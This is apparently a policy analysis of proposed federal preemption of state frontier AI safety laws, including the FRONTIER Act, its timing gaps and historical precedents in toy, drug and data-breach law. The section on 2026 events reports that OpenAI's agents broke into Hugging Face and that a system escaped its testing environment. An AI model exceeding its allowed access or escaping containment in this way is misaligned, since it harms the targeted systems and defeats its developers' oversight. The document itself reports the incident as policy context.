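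The clause may also reach companies that have no duties under the rest of the bill. The federal duties apply to developers of models above 10^26 operations, while the clause protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. For disclosure and audits this probably makes little difference, because the bill defines catastrophic risk only in terms of frontier models. But the paragraph on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no minimum size. If a state required every chatbot company to report cases in which its product had encouraged an adult to commit suicide, a small developer could argue that the federal law barred the requirement, even though the developer had no federal duty to report. The paragraph's heading would help the state because it refers to frontier AI, and the exception for rules on use might also help. Limiting the clause to companies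 with a federal duty on the same subject would remove the doubt.

Some parts of the state laws fall outside the three subjects. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably remain, because they concern what employees disclose and the federal clause covers what developers disclose. That matters because the July text has no whistleblower section of its own. It is less clear whether New York's registration requirement would remain. Ownership details are not information about catastrophic risk, but the paragraph on auditing includes "registration" among the requirements it covers.

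California's lawsuit against OpenAI could also continue, since the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance apply to every business. But the state could have trouble adding a claim that OpenAI acted unlawfully by violating SB 53, because a court might treat that claim as an attempt to enforce a preempted law.

The exception for state purchasing might let California refuse to buy AI services from any developer that did not publish a plan meeting SB 53's standards. The state would lose the power to fine the developer but could still withhold contracts, which many developers want.

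The July clause covers a narrower subject than the June draft but would last longer. The June bar would have ended after three years, along with the federal reporting duties and CAISI's authority to run the system. States could then have resumed enforcing any old laws they had not repealed. Section 9 has no expiry date, so a hastily written ceiling would remain until Congress changed it.

Other proposals also limit the states. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which seems close to what the July text would do. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that combines preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block unsafe models. The Senate draft would give states more in return than the House bill does,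 though the value of the exchange would depend on how many state laws it displaced.

### Deciding which state rules are stricter

In her 19 November summary, Trahan calls her version of the clause "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reports. Her House colleagues Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer describe their SAFE AI Act similarly. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, the Republican sponsor, talks about leaving room for Utah to set its own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

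A floor is easy to apply to a number such as a minimum wage, but harder to apply when the federal and state statutes have dozens of clauses and each statute is stricter in some respects. The next table assumes that Congress enacts the duties in the July text with a floor and that courts compare the laws provision by provision.

| Subject | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | What would happen to the state rule |
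|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Displaced |
| Stolen model weights | Reportable only after a death or injury | Reportable at once | Displaced |
| False statements | Any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Knowing falsehoods in a transparency report | Kept |
| Companies that need a safety plan | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Disputed, because each covers companies the other omits |
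| Topics in the plan | Ten | Nine, with federal minimum requirements | Disputed |

Comparing whole laws would avoid this mixture, but someone would have to decide whether a broad ban on false statements outweighs a slow reporting deadline, which could take years of litigation. Congress could more simply preempt a state rule only if a company cannot obey both it and the federal rule. California's 15-day reporting deadline could then stay without harm, because a developer that reports within 72 hours also meets it. Alternatively, Congress could have a federal agency compare the laws, but an administration hostile to state regulation might find most state laws weaker than the federal one.

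### The months with neither law

The timing of the July text is a more serious defect than its scope. Section 9 has no effective date, so by default it would take effect when the president signs the bill, but most of the federal duties start later. If the clause displaces the existing state laws, as its sponsors intend, developers would lose their state duties on the day of signing and take on the federal replacements over the following year.

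The table again supposes that the president signs the bill on 1 February 2027.

| Duty | In force under state law on that date? | Federal duty begins | Time with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety plan | Yes, in California and New York | 1 February 2028 | One year |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes, in all three states | When the federal channel opens, due by 31 July 2027 | Up to 180 days |
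| Send regular summaries of risk from internal use | Yes, in California and New York | After the channel opens, with the first summary perhaps three months later | Six to nine months |
| Warn the authorities within 24 hours of a deadly danger | Yes | 1 February 2027 | None |
| Publish a transparency report at release | Yes, in all three states | 1 February 2027 | None |
| Hire an outside auditor | No, Illinois begins on 1 January 2028 | 1 February 2028 | One month |

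The text does not prevent this, because it has no transition rule and does not delay preemption until the matching federal duty takes effect. A state could argue that "new" obligations exclude those already in force. That reading would close most of the gap, but the sponsors' own summary contradicts it.

The gap in incident reporting would probably matter less than the table suggests. State definitions usually require a death or injury, so few reports to the states would be lost, and the 24-hour warning would apply throughout. The gap in safety plans is worse. For a year, no statute would stop a company from withdrawing its plan, or from keeping it online and ignoring it. Most of the leading developers would probably keep their plans, as they did before 2026, and those that had signed the European Union's code of practice would still need one in Europe. But they could weaken their plans without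 having to explain why.

The gap would matter most if Congress passed the law in response to an incident. Suppose that in January 2027 a developer ignored its safety plan, a serious incident followed, and Congress passed the July text within weeks. California's attorney general might then be unable to sue, because the clause forbids a state to "enforce" a displaced law and makes no exception for earlier violations. The federal attorney general could not sue either, because the federal duty to follow a plan would not apply until 2028. A court might rule that the clause covers only later conduct, but the developer would have a good chance of escaping liability under both frontier laws.

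The Institute for Security and Technology warned in June that Congress could displace state law long before the federal methods and assessors meant to replace it existed. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of this problem because companies would have to produce a safety plan after a year even if the department had not finished its regulations. But incident reporting would depend on the new Under Secretary opening the reporting channel on time, and the bill sets no consequence if the Under Secretary misses the deadline.

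Congress could fix most of this with one sentence providing that a state requirement remains enforceable until the corresponding federal duty applies and developers can comply with it, and afterward for conduct before then. The second condition matters because agencies miss deadlines. A bill that tied preemption to the 180-day date alone would leave a gap if the channel did not open until October.

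A federal floor also needs a provision delaying preemption until the federal reporting system is running. Otherwise, a court applying Trahan's version on the first day might find California's 15-day deadline weaker than the federal 72-hour one and displace it, even though no federal office could yet receive a report. Equivalence avoids this problem because the state decides when the federal system is working well enough to rely on.

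### What the president has tried without Congress

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without a statute. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the Justice Department to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also makes states with AI laws deemed "onerous" ineligible for the part of their federal broadband grants not spent on building networks.

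An order of this kind directs federal officials and can sometimes set conditions on federal money, but it cannot cancel a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Whether the administration can withhold the broadband money depends on what Congress allowed when it created the grants.

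After the order, the White House published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026 that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement. The commission's theory is that federal regulation overrides a state law such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict, even if Congress never expressly said so. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

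The first court test came in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built around notices to the public. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may have hastened the change, but that does not mean Colorado would have lost.

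In Utah, a White House letter appeared to stop HB 286, a bill on safety plans and child protection by state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate after the White House told the chamber's leader in February that it was "categorically opposed."

Federal pressure has had less effect on the states with frontier laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the executive order and the final version in March, and Pritzker signed SB 315 in July. The task force does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws. The commission's theory would also be weak against them, because it depends on a conflict with a federal scheme, and Congress has not created such a scheme for frontier models.

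That would change once Congress passed a frontier law. If the law did not address state laws, the task force could argue that SB 53 interfered with the new federal system and ask a court to strike it down. An emergency bill that omitted preemption to save time would therefore leave state laws open to challenge. A short clause preserving state law would reduce that risk.

### Uniformity against state experiments

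The technology industry's main argument is that companies operating nationwide need one set of rules. Keith reported that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, said at a panel on 1 December, "The real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" He warned that states might define AI products differently and that the cost would fall hardest on small businesses, some of which might stop offering services in the more difficult states.

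CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends mostly on the group's assumption about how much state laws slow adoption. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131.

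The estimate covers state AI laws in general and offers little support for displacing the frontier laws. Only three states have them, the texts are nearly the same, and small businesses do not train models with more than 10^26 operations. The case for preemption would be stronger if twenty states each required their own audit, because a developer would have to give twenty sets of auditors access to sensitive material, which is expensive and increases the chance of a leak. The number of state laws may well grow, since Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in Utah and Massachusetts is considering a frontier bill.

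Another argument for federal control concerns authority more than cost. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who cited *The Federalist* on the need for national rules in commerce, told a House Judiciary hearing that threats to national security and economic stability make frontier models a federal matter. In practice, a California law decides how companies treat people in other states, who never voted on it. That is a fair objection, even when California's rule is a good one.

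Opponents of a ceiling answer that states have acted while Congress has not. "These are laboratories of democracy," Fiefia told the December panel, calling a three-year bar on state laws "a lifetime in AI". The June draft set a three-year term, and the July clause would last longer. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, said the June draft would turn a floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling".

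The record of the frontier laws gives fairly good support to the case for state experiments. Federal drafters could choose between two reporting deadlines and borrow an audit clause that only Illinois had enacted. If a federal ceiling on state laws had been in place from 2025, Congress would have had fewer versions to choose from. But nobody yet knows which version reduces danger, and audits have not begun anywhere.

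The two sides are closer on frontier safety than on AI law in general. The National Governors Association agreed on 22 November that the federal government should oversee risks of national and international scope, while states govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and accepts a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Courts could then settle direct conflicts between state and federal law as they usually do.

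Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, rejected the June draft, telling Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The July text would meet that test on incident reporting once the federal channel opened, and probably on audits. It would fail on false statements, where the federal rule is much narrower than California's, and on safety plans during the first year.

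## Earlier crises in which Congress had a state law to copy

After a wave of toy recalls in 2007, Congress copied much of a California ban on chemicals that soften plastic. After contaminated injections caused a deadly outbreak in 2012, it created a national system for tracing medicines and displaced the one California was about to start. After hackers took personal data in 2017 from Equifax, a credit-reporting company, Congress passed no general law requiring companies to notify people of such thefts, although California had passed one fifteen years earlier and nearly every state had followed.

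The two laws that passed each took about a year or longer. In both, the part taken from state law had little to do with the harm that alarmed the public.

### Toys: the 2007 recalls and California's phthalate ban

Companies recalled a record number of products in 2007. Mattel, RC2 and other companies pulled millions of toys from shelves, mainly because of lead in the paint, according to a news report republished in the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *U.S. Consumer Bill Partially Bans Plastic Softener* (2008). Senator Mark Pryor, an Arkansas Democrat who managed the Senate's reform bill, showed his colleagues a calendar of the toy recalls and said that every toy on it came from China, according to the Congressional Record's *The Consumer Product Safety Commission Reform Act* (2008).

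California's AB 1108 dealt with a different hazard, phthalates, which are chemicals that make plastic flexible. Some phthalates damage the reproductive organs of young rodents. Scientists suspected similar effects in people but had not proved them, according to the Congressional Research Service's November 2008 paper *Phthalates in Plastics and Possible Human Health Effects*. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed the bill in October 2007. It had barely passed, by 41 votes to 34 in the Assembly and 21 to 18 in the state Senate, according to the online file *Children's Product Safety*.

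The US House of Representatives passed a product-safety bill in December 2007 without a phthalate rule. Its Energy and Commerce Committee explained that it had learned of the possible danger late and planned to return to it. In the Senate, Dianne Feinstein of California offered an amendment modeled on her state's phthalate ban, and the Senate included it in the bill it passed in March 2008. Supporters of the ban thus attached it to a bill that had gained momentum from concern about lead paint, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

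House and Senate negotiators agreed on the final text of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act on 28 July. The House passed it by 424 to 1 and the Senate by 89 to 3, and President George W. Bush signed it on 14 August (Crowell & Moring's *President Bush Signs into Law the "Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008"*). Members were voting on the whole act, which included a rule that had passed only narrowly in Sacramento, and few would have wanted to oppose safer toys that summer.

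The state text saved time. Feinstein could propose a fully drafted ban within five months of Schwarzenegger's signature because California had already chosen the chemicals, the limit and the types of product, mostly by borrowing from European rules. Congress still changed much of it.

| | California AB 1108 | Federal act |
|---|---|---|
| Phthalates DEHP, DBP and BBP | At most 0.1% in any toy or child-care article | Same limit, for toys for ages 12 and under and child-care articles for ages 3 and under |
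| Phthalates DINP, DIDP and DnOP | At most 0.1% in products for under-threes that a child can put in its mouth | Same limit, for child-care articles and any toy that a child can put in its mouth, until an expert panel had studied them |
| Substitutes | Companies must use the least toxic alternative and avoid certain carcinogens and reproductive toxicants | No rule |
| Start date | 1 January 2009 | 10 February 2009 |

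The act made the ban on the second group of chemicals provisional because the evidence against them was weaker. The Congressional Research Service judged the scientific case strong for DEHP, perhaps adequate for DINP, and weak for DIDP and DnOP. Instead of copying the weaker parts as permanent law, Congress kept the provisional limits in force until the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that oversees toys, received the panel's report and issued a final rule. This was sensible, since nobody had time to settle whether the limits were justified, but it was slow. The commission's *Prohibition of Children's Toys and Child Care Articles Containing Specified Phthalates* (2017) appeared more than nine years after Bush signed the act.

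Congress also dropped the rule on substitutes, which was a bigger loss. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that new toy formulas might pose more risk than the old ones, and companies generally did not have to test replacement chemicals. Congress did, however, expressly let states keep regulating the substitutes.

It was unclear even to people close to the act whether it set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. According to the July news report, negotiators had agreed not to preempt state rules. The office of Senator Barbara Boxer, one of the negotiators, announced that California's key consumer laws would "remain strong". A few months later, the Congressional Research Service concluded that the federal limits displaced any state limit that was not identical, unless the commission granted the state an exemption for a stricter rule. The California Department of Justice argued in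 *Implementation of California State Law Restricting Phthalates* (2008), a letter to the commission, that AB 1108 survived because its limits matched the federal ones wherever both applied and no federal standard existed for the remaining products.

California overstated how closely its rule matched the federal one. A chewable toy for six-year-olds that contained 1% DINP would have broken the federal rule but not California's. The state's argument was still reasonable, because California did not set a different limit for that toy. In practice the act was close to a ceiling for these six chemicals, though states could have matching rules. The ambiguity may have helped the negotiators, since each side could claim to have won. Ambiguity would be less useful in a frontier AI law, because companies and states would quickly be in court over what counts as a "new" obligation.

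The toy law avoided the gap that the July text of the FRONTIER Act would create. Under the older statute that governs the commission, a federal standard displaces state rules only while it "is in effect and applies" to the product. California could therefore start enforcing its ban on 1 January 2009, forty days before the federal ban began. Federal drafters could adapt this wording for a transition rule.

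The start date still caused a dispute. On 17 November 2008 the commission's top lawyer wrote that the federal limits covered only products made after 10 February 2009. On that reading, shops could have sold older stock for years, and members of Congress protested that they had meant to stop those sales too. California's ban applied to anything on sale from 1 January, whenever it was made. Both statutes prohibited sales as well as manufacture, so similar wording did not guarantee that a federal agency would interpret it the same way.

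Congress also let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards, which bears on the FRONTIER Act. Pryor, a former attorney general himself, argued that states could police the shops at no cost to the federal government. Business groups feared a flood of lawsuits and dozens of different standards. The Senate bill met them partway:

- An attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation, but could not claim damages.
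- The state had to notify the commission 60 days before suing, and the commission could join the case.
- A state could not sue while the commission had its own case under way.

Pryor added that states had held a similar power under the Federal Hazardous Substances Act for more than ten years without abusing it. The Senate also rejected, 56 to 39, an amendment that would have let judges make a state that lost its case pay the company's legal costs (Congressional Record's *Consumer Product Safety* (2008)). The final act let attorneys general seek court orders against violations. The FRONTIER Act would also let them sue for penalties, though it too would pause state cases during a federal one.

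### Medicines: the meningitis outbreak and California's tracing law

In September 2012 federal and state health officials began investigating cases of fungal meningitis, a rare infection of the membranes around the brain. On 4 October the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed that the source was contaminated steroid injections from the New England Compounding Center in Massachusetts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Resources on Federal Oversight of Compounding Pharmacies* (2013). A compounding pharmacy mixes medicines itself instead of selling a manufacturer's finished product. The outbreak sickened 751 people and killed 64 (Senate debate, Congressional Record, 2013).

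Angry members of Congress asked the FDA at several hearings why it had not acted on earlier warnings about the pharmacy. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, the agency answered that it lacked the authority to inspect compounders as it inspected ordinary drug manufacturers because of conflicting court rulings and Congress's own laws. A Senate committee unanimously approved a bill on compounding on 22 May 2013.

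Drug companies and wholesalers wanted a federal law on a different subject, the tracking of medicines. California's "e-pedigree" program, due to start in 2015, would have required an electronic record of each medicine's changes of ownership between the factory and the pharmacy. These records help pharmacies recognize counterfeit or stolen drugs. Companies faced the cost of complying with California's rules and perhaps with different rules in other states, since Florida also had a pedigree law. An industry alliance that included the major drug manufacturers spent more than 20 months negotiating a national alternative, according to Healthcare Packaging's *DQSA would replace the patchwork*. If those talks ended when the House voted in the fall of 2013, they began around the start of 2012, months before the outbreak.

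A House draft from May 2013 was still a separate tracing bill, and it already had a section headed "Uniform national policy" (U.S. Congress). Congress then combined compounding and tracing in one bill, the Drug Quality and Security Act, as Titles I and II. The bill stalled in October amid a government shutdown and a debt crisis, even after 64 deaths (Gaffney, 2013, *As Compounding and Supply Chain Legislation Stalls out, Groups Urge Passage*). The Senate passed it by voice vote on 18 November, and President Barack Obama signed it on 27 November, about fourteen months after the investigation began.

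Title II did not address the cause of the outbreak, which was contamination at the pharmacy that made the injections, though a tracing record might have shown which clinics had received them. Title I addressed the contamination problem, but critics thought it too weak. It let compounders choose to become "outsourcing facilities," and RAPS noted that compounders working within one state stayed under state pharmacy boards, not the FDA. Representative Morgan Griffith, who helped write the provisions, claimed that they would have stopped the Massachusetts pharmacy from escaping notice.

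Congress replaced California's tracing law more than it copied it. The new statute barred states from keeping or creating any tracing requirement "inconsistent with, more stringent than, or in addition to" the federal ones. U.S. Code's *Uniform national policy* shows that the bar took effect the day Obama signed the act and specifically named paper and electronic pedigree systems. Although the clause set a clear ceiling on state requirements, the FDA later published draft guidance to explain what it displaced.

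The federal requirements took effect much more slowly than the ban on state rules. The law firm Pillsbury gives 27 November 2023 as the deadline for an electronic system that could trace each package through every stage of distribution. That was ten years after enactment and nearly nine years after California had planned to start. Companies had to meet some federal requirements in the meantime, and Rodgers observed in *A perspective on DQSA, preemption, and pedigree* that they could reuse what they had already invested for California. Industry therefore got uniform rules and more time to comply, at little sacrifice.

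The preemption clause in the July text of the FRONTIER Act resembles the drug law's more than the toy law's, because it would also displace state rules at once and phase in most of the federal duties later. The gap before federal duties applied did less immediate harm in 2013, because California's program had not begun and patients lost only a protection they were expecting. A frontier AI law with the same timing would suspend duties that companies already follow.

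This history also offers little support for the idea that a state text saves drafting time. California already had a tracing law, yet the industry spent longer negotiating its replacement than Congress took to respond to the outbreak. The California program instead gave companies a date by which they wanted Congress to act.

### Personal data: the Equifax breach and no general federal law

In 2002 California became the first state to require companies to notify people when a security breach exposed their personal data. The law, SB 1386, took effect in 2003 and soon became the model for other states, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. In 2018 South Dakota and Alabama became the last of the fifty states to adopt such laws, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification in the United States 2022 Report* (2022).

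Congress had many chances to turn the idea into a general federal law. In 2005 and 2006, eight congressional committees had jurisdiction over some part of the subject, according to the Congressional Research Service. By June 2008, another Congressional Research Service (2008) paper listed many bills. One passed the House that month by voice vote but covered only the information systems of federal agencies and their contractors.

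By 2015 forty-seven states had data breach notification laws, and the main argument was over how a federal law would affect them. Obama proposed a national standard that January. At a House hearing, Leonard Lance, a New Jersey Republican, said that a federal law would work only if it preempted the state ones (Roll Call's *Identity Theft Is a Federal Standard Really the Answer* (2015)). A lobbyist for large retailers told Roll Call that adding another law to the existing 47 "doesn't accomplish much".

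The Equifax breach in 2017 was the kind of event that advocates expect to break such a deadlock. The privacy group EPIC told senators that it was one of the worst breaches in the country's history. Equifax had taken about six weeks to announce it. But the breach hardened opposition to a federal ceiling on state protections. In testimony to a House committee that October, Moy (2017) urged Congress not to weaken or remove existing state protections, and to let state attorneys general enforce any federal standard.

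House members proposed legislation that would have done what she warned against. An EPIC notice, *House Draft Data Security Bill Preempts Stronger State Safeguards* (2018), described a draft that would have displaced stronger state laws and made companies liable only for breaches "reasonably likely to result in identity theft, fraud, or economic loss". That September, Ed Mierzwinski of the consumer group PIRG attacked another bill, H.R. 6743, in *Latest Trojan Horse Data Breach Bill (HR6743-Luetkemeyer)*. He suggested calling it the "Equifax Protection Act" because it would shield Equifax, banks and debt collectors from tougher state rules. More than nine years after the Equifax breach, Congress does not appear to have passed a general breach notification law.

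Preemption explains much of this failure, because each side preferred the existing state laws to the other side's bill. Companies operating nationwide were already following the state rules, and a federal floor would have added another, so they wanted a federal law only if it replaced the state ones. Consumer groups already had notification laws in nearly every state, and a federal ceiling weaker than the best of those laws would have left many people worse off.

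A compromise like the one on toys would have been harder to write for data breaches. The phthalate dispute was mainly about a percentage and a list of chemicals, which two laws can easily share. Breach laws differ on what counts as personal data or as a breach, how quickly companies must report, who is exempt and what victims can claim (R Street Institute, 2021). A federal bill could match a state law on one of these points and be weaker on another, and a federal floor for frontier AI has the same problem.

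Preemption was not the only obstacle. A bill that cleared the House Financial Services Committee in 2015 would have required retailers to tell customers about breaches but let banks choose whether to do so, according to the National Retail Federation. The federation, which lobbies for retailers, says it stopped the bill because any such law should cover every business that handles customers' data. This is a lobby's account of its own success, but it suggests that agreement on preemption would not by itself have united the companies. Eight committees were involved, which probably made agreement even harder.

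A federal law also had less to add as the years passed. Dempsey, in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*, regards the state laws as, in effect, a nationwide rule. As they spread, supporters of a federal law could no longer cite their most embarrassing fact, that some Americans had no right to be told of a breach. The Equifax case was mostly a failure to protect data, which a notification law would not have prevented. In August 2025, the Congressional Research Service was still calling preemption a key question for any federal privacy law.

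### What separated the successes from the failure

In the two successful cases, companies faced a state deadline that had not yet arrived (1 January 2009 for toy sellers and 2015 for drug companies), so federal action could still change what they had to do, or when. SB 1386 had been in force for fourteen years when the Equifax breach happened, so companies had already mostly adapted to it. The drug industry responded to its deadline by negotiating a federal bill. The toy case is weaker evidence that a deadline makes industry cooperate, because Feinstein (2008), in *Consumer Product Safety Modernization Act*, recalled strong opposition from industry. She also noted that Wal-Mart, Toys "R" Us and Target had already promised to stop selling products containing phthalates, which must have made the federal ban easier to accept.

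Congress also attached both state ideas to larger bills, adding the phthalate ban to a reform of the product-safety commission that had already passed the House and drug tracing to the compounding bill. Breach notification was usually the main subject of its own bill, so it lacked a more popular measure to help it pass despite disputes among industries and committees.

The third difference was that the drug and toy laws settled how federal rules would affect state law, though the toy law did so untidily. The drug act displaced state tracing rules completely, while the phthalate ban allowed matching state limits and left the regulation of substitutes to the states. No version of the breach bills satisfied both the companies and the consumer groups.

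Frontier AI has some features of each case. SB 53 is already in force, as SB 1386 was, and it costs the leading developers little, so it gives them no urgent reason to want a federal law. Illinois's 2028 audit requirement is closer to California's drug-tracing deadline, but such a deadline makes companies want a federal law that removes the state requirement rather than one that copies it. The July and November versions of the FRONTIER Act take opposite positions on preemption, the dispute most likely to cause a deadlock like the one over breach notification.

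Three chosen cases can prove very little. All three differences are present in the successes and absent from the failure, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered, or whether any did. Other patterns fit equally well. For example, the parties split control of the elected branches in 2008 and 2013 but not in 2017 and 2018, which does not show that divided government makes safety laws easier to pass. A proper test would need to include crises in which Congress ignored a relevant state law, as well as federal copies of state laws that passed without a crisis.

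Hindsight also affects how the cases look. The drug bill now seems to have been on its way to passage, but in October 2013 it was stalled, and if it had died then it would count as another failure. H.R. 6743 now seems to have had no chance of passing, but in September 2018 consumer advocates expected a vote on it. The evidence is better for two narrower points. No shock in these cases produced a federal law within weeks, and having a state text available did not ensure that Congress would copy it.

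The following table counts the toy case from the months when recalls dominated the news, May to September 2007.

| | Toys | Medicines | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | Recalls of 2007, mainly over lead paint | Meningitis outbreak of September 2012 | Equifax breach of 2017 |
| State text | California's phthalate ban, AB 1108 | California's e-pedigree law | California's SB 1386, with versions in all fifty states by 2018 |
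| Was it in force? | No, due on 1 January 2009 | No, due in 2015 | Yes, since 2003 |
| What Congress did with it | Copied the limits, made half the ban provisional and dropped the rule on substitutes | Replaced it with a federal system phased in over ten years | Passed no general law |
| Time from shock to enactment | 11 to 15 months | About 14 months | No enactment after more than nine years |
| Did the state idea address the cause of the shock? | No | No | Only the delay in telling people |
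| Larger bill that carried it | Reform of the product-safety commission | Compounding bill | None |
| Floor or ceiling | Close to a ceiling, with matching state limits allowed | Ceiling from the day of signing | Never settled |

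## The AI incidents of 2026 and the response in Congress

Supporters of the state template predict that Congress will draw on it after an AI incident, and the break-in at Hugging Face gave Congress a chance to do so. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents were responsible, and two days later six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which adapts the state rules on safety plans, audits and incident reports. By early December neither chamber had voted on the bill, and no committee appears to have held a hearing on it.

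These events only partly test whether state laws become templates for federal legislation after an AI incident. The break-in injured nobody, so it cannot show how Congress would act after a disaster. The November elections also changed the negotiations by giving Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, for reasons that may have had little to do with OpenAI's agents.

### From the disclosure to the election

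The bill's sponsors immediately linked it to the break-in. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Houchin said that "just this week" an advanced system had escaped its developer's testing environment. Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire". He thought the bill was imperfect but wanted one that the current Congress could pass and the president would sign.

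The break-in gave the sponsors a new argument for their bill, but it can have had little influence on the text, which was nearly finished by then. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) has 21 July in its file name, and the office's copy of the bill is time-stamped 10:56 a.m. on 22 July, the morning after OpenAI's disclosure. Trahan had already told reporters on 9 June that "something needs to happen this year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

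The same is probably true of Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems, under rules due 90 days after enactment, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill went to the Homeland Security Committee, while the FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce and to Science.

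Neither bill moved quickly. On 16 September Liccardo and 106 other House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. A day later, Saxena reported, Obernolte said the eleven less contested bills split from his June draft had cleared the Science Committee but not reached the floor. "It is a frustratingly slow process," he said. He still hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and the House could vote on a combined package in December.

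The House could act on AI when members agreed. On the same day as the Democrats' letter, it voted 417 to 3 for a bill on who pays for the power lines and other grid upgrades that large data centers need, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill is easy to support because it only directs state regulators to consider new rules. The issue also affects voters' electricity bills, whereas few voters had any contact with the systems that OpenAI's agents attacked.

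### The White House accord

President Trump offered a voluntary alternative to legislation on 29 September. He and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which the companies would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court.

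The accord asks for an outside auditor, which California and New York dropped from their laws. But it has no fines, and press accounts do not mention a duty to report incidents to the government. Ignoring the accord would not in itself break any law. A state attorney general might still use a company's broken public promise as evidence of deception, much as California's suit against OpenAI relies on the company's assurances about its test environments.

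The accord could have weakened the case for legislation, since Kingdon argues that policy windows can close when people believe officials have done enough. Some senators were not satisfied. On the day of the signing, Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, wanted a special committee to coordinate AI policy. In October Maria Cantwell of Washington, a senior Democrat on technology policy, published a framework that included safety standards, continuous testing and reporting of serious failures. It is harder to know whether the accord reassured Republicans, who controlled the agenda in both chambers.

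### From the election to December

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and took the Senate by 56 to 44. They will not take control until 3 January 2027, but the result affected the FRONTIER Act within weeks. On 9 November Lieu, whom House Democrats later elected to their fourth-ranking post, said he would reject a bill that made federal standards a ceiling. On 19 November Trahan published the summary of her rewrite, which makes the bill's federal standards a floor instead of a ceiling, although Obernolte had not accepted her changes.

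The proposal Trahan summarized would also let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). That would fill the gap in the July text between nonbinding advice and emergency orders, though much will depend on the wording, which Trahan had not released by the end of November.

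The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have had the November hearing that Obernolte planned. On 1 December a subcommittee of the House Science Committee held an AI hearing on a more positive subject, titled *Innovation at Work* (2026). A subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee scheduled a hearing for 10 December on readiness for a major incident, titled *Not If, But When*. Its witness list has three cybersecurity specialists and a fellow of a research institute, but nobody from a company that builds frontier models.

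The AI legislation most likely to pass in the last weeks of the year concerned chip exports. In November a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia and suspected Chinese intelligence activity led its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign, and the board reinstated him eleven days later. Members of both parties then pushed to use the annual defense bill to limit chip exports. They could draw on four existing bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Both Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding restrictions. No comparable push to add the FRONTIER Act's safety rules is evident. As of 1 December, Congress had not finished the defense bill.

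The chip debate illustrates the template idea better than the response to the break-in does. After a shock, members took up provisions that were already drafted, and a bill that Congress passes every year was available to carry them. The safety bill also had finished provisions, but it lacked comparable support from the leaders of both parties. LawAI noted in June that Obernolte and Trahan were relatively junior members who did not appear to have their leaders' support.

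### Separating the incidents from the election

The dates help to show which changes followed the break-in and which followed the vote.

| | Before the disclosure on 21 July | From the disclosure to the election on 3 November | From the election to early December |
|---|---|---|---|
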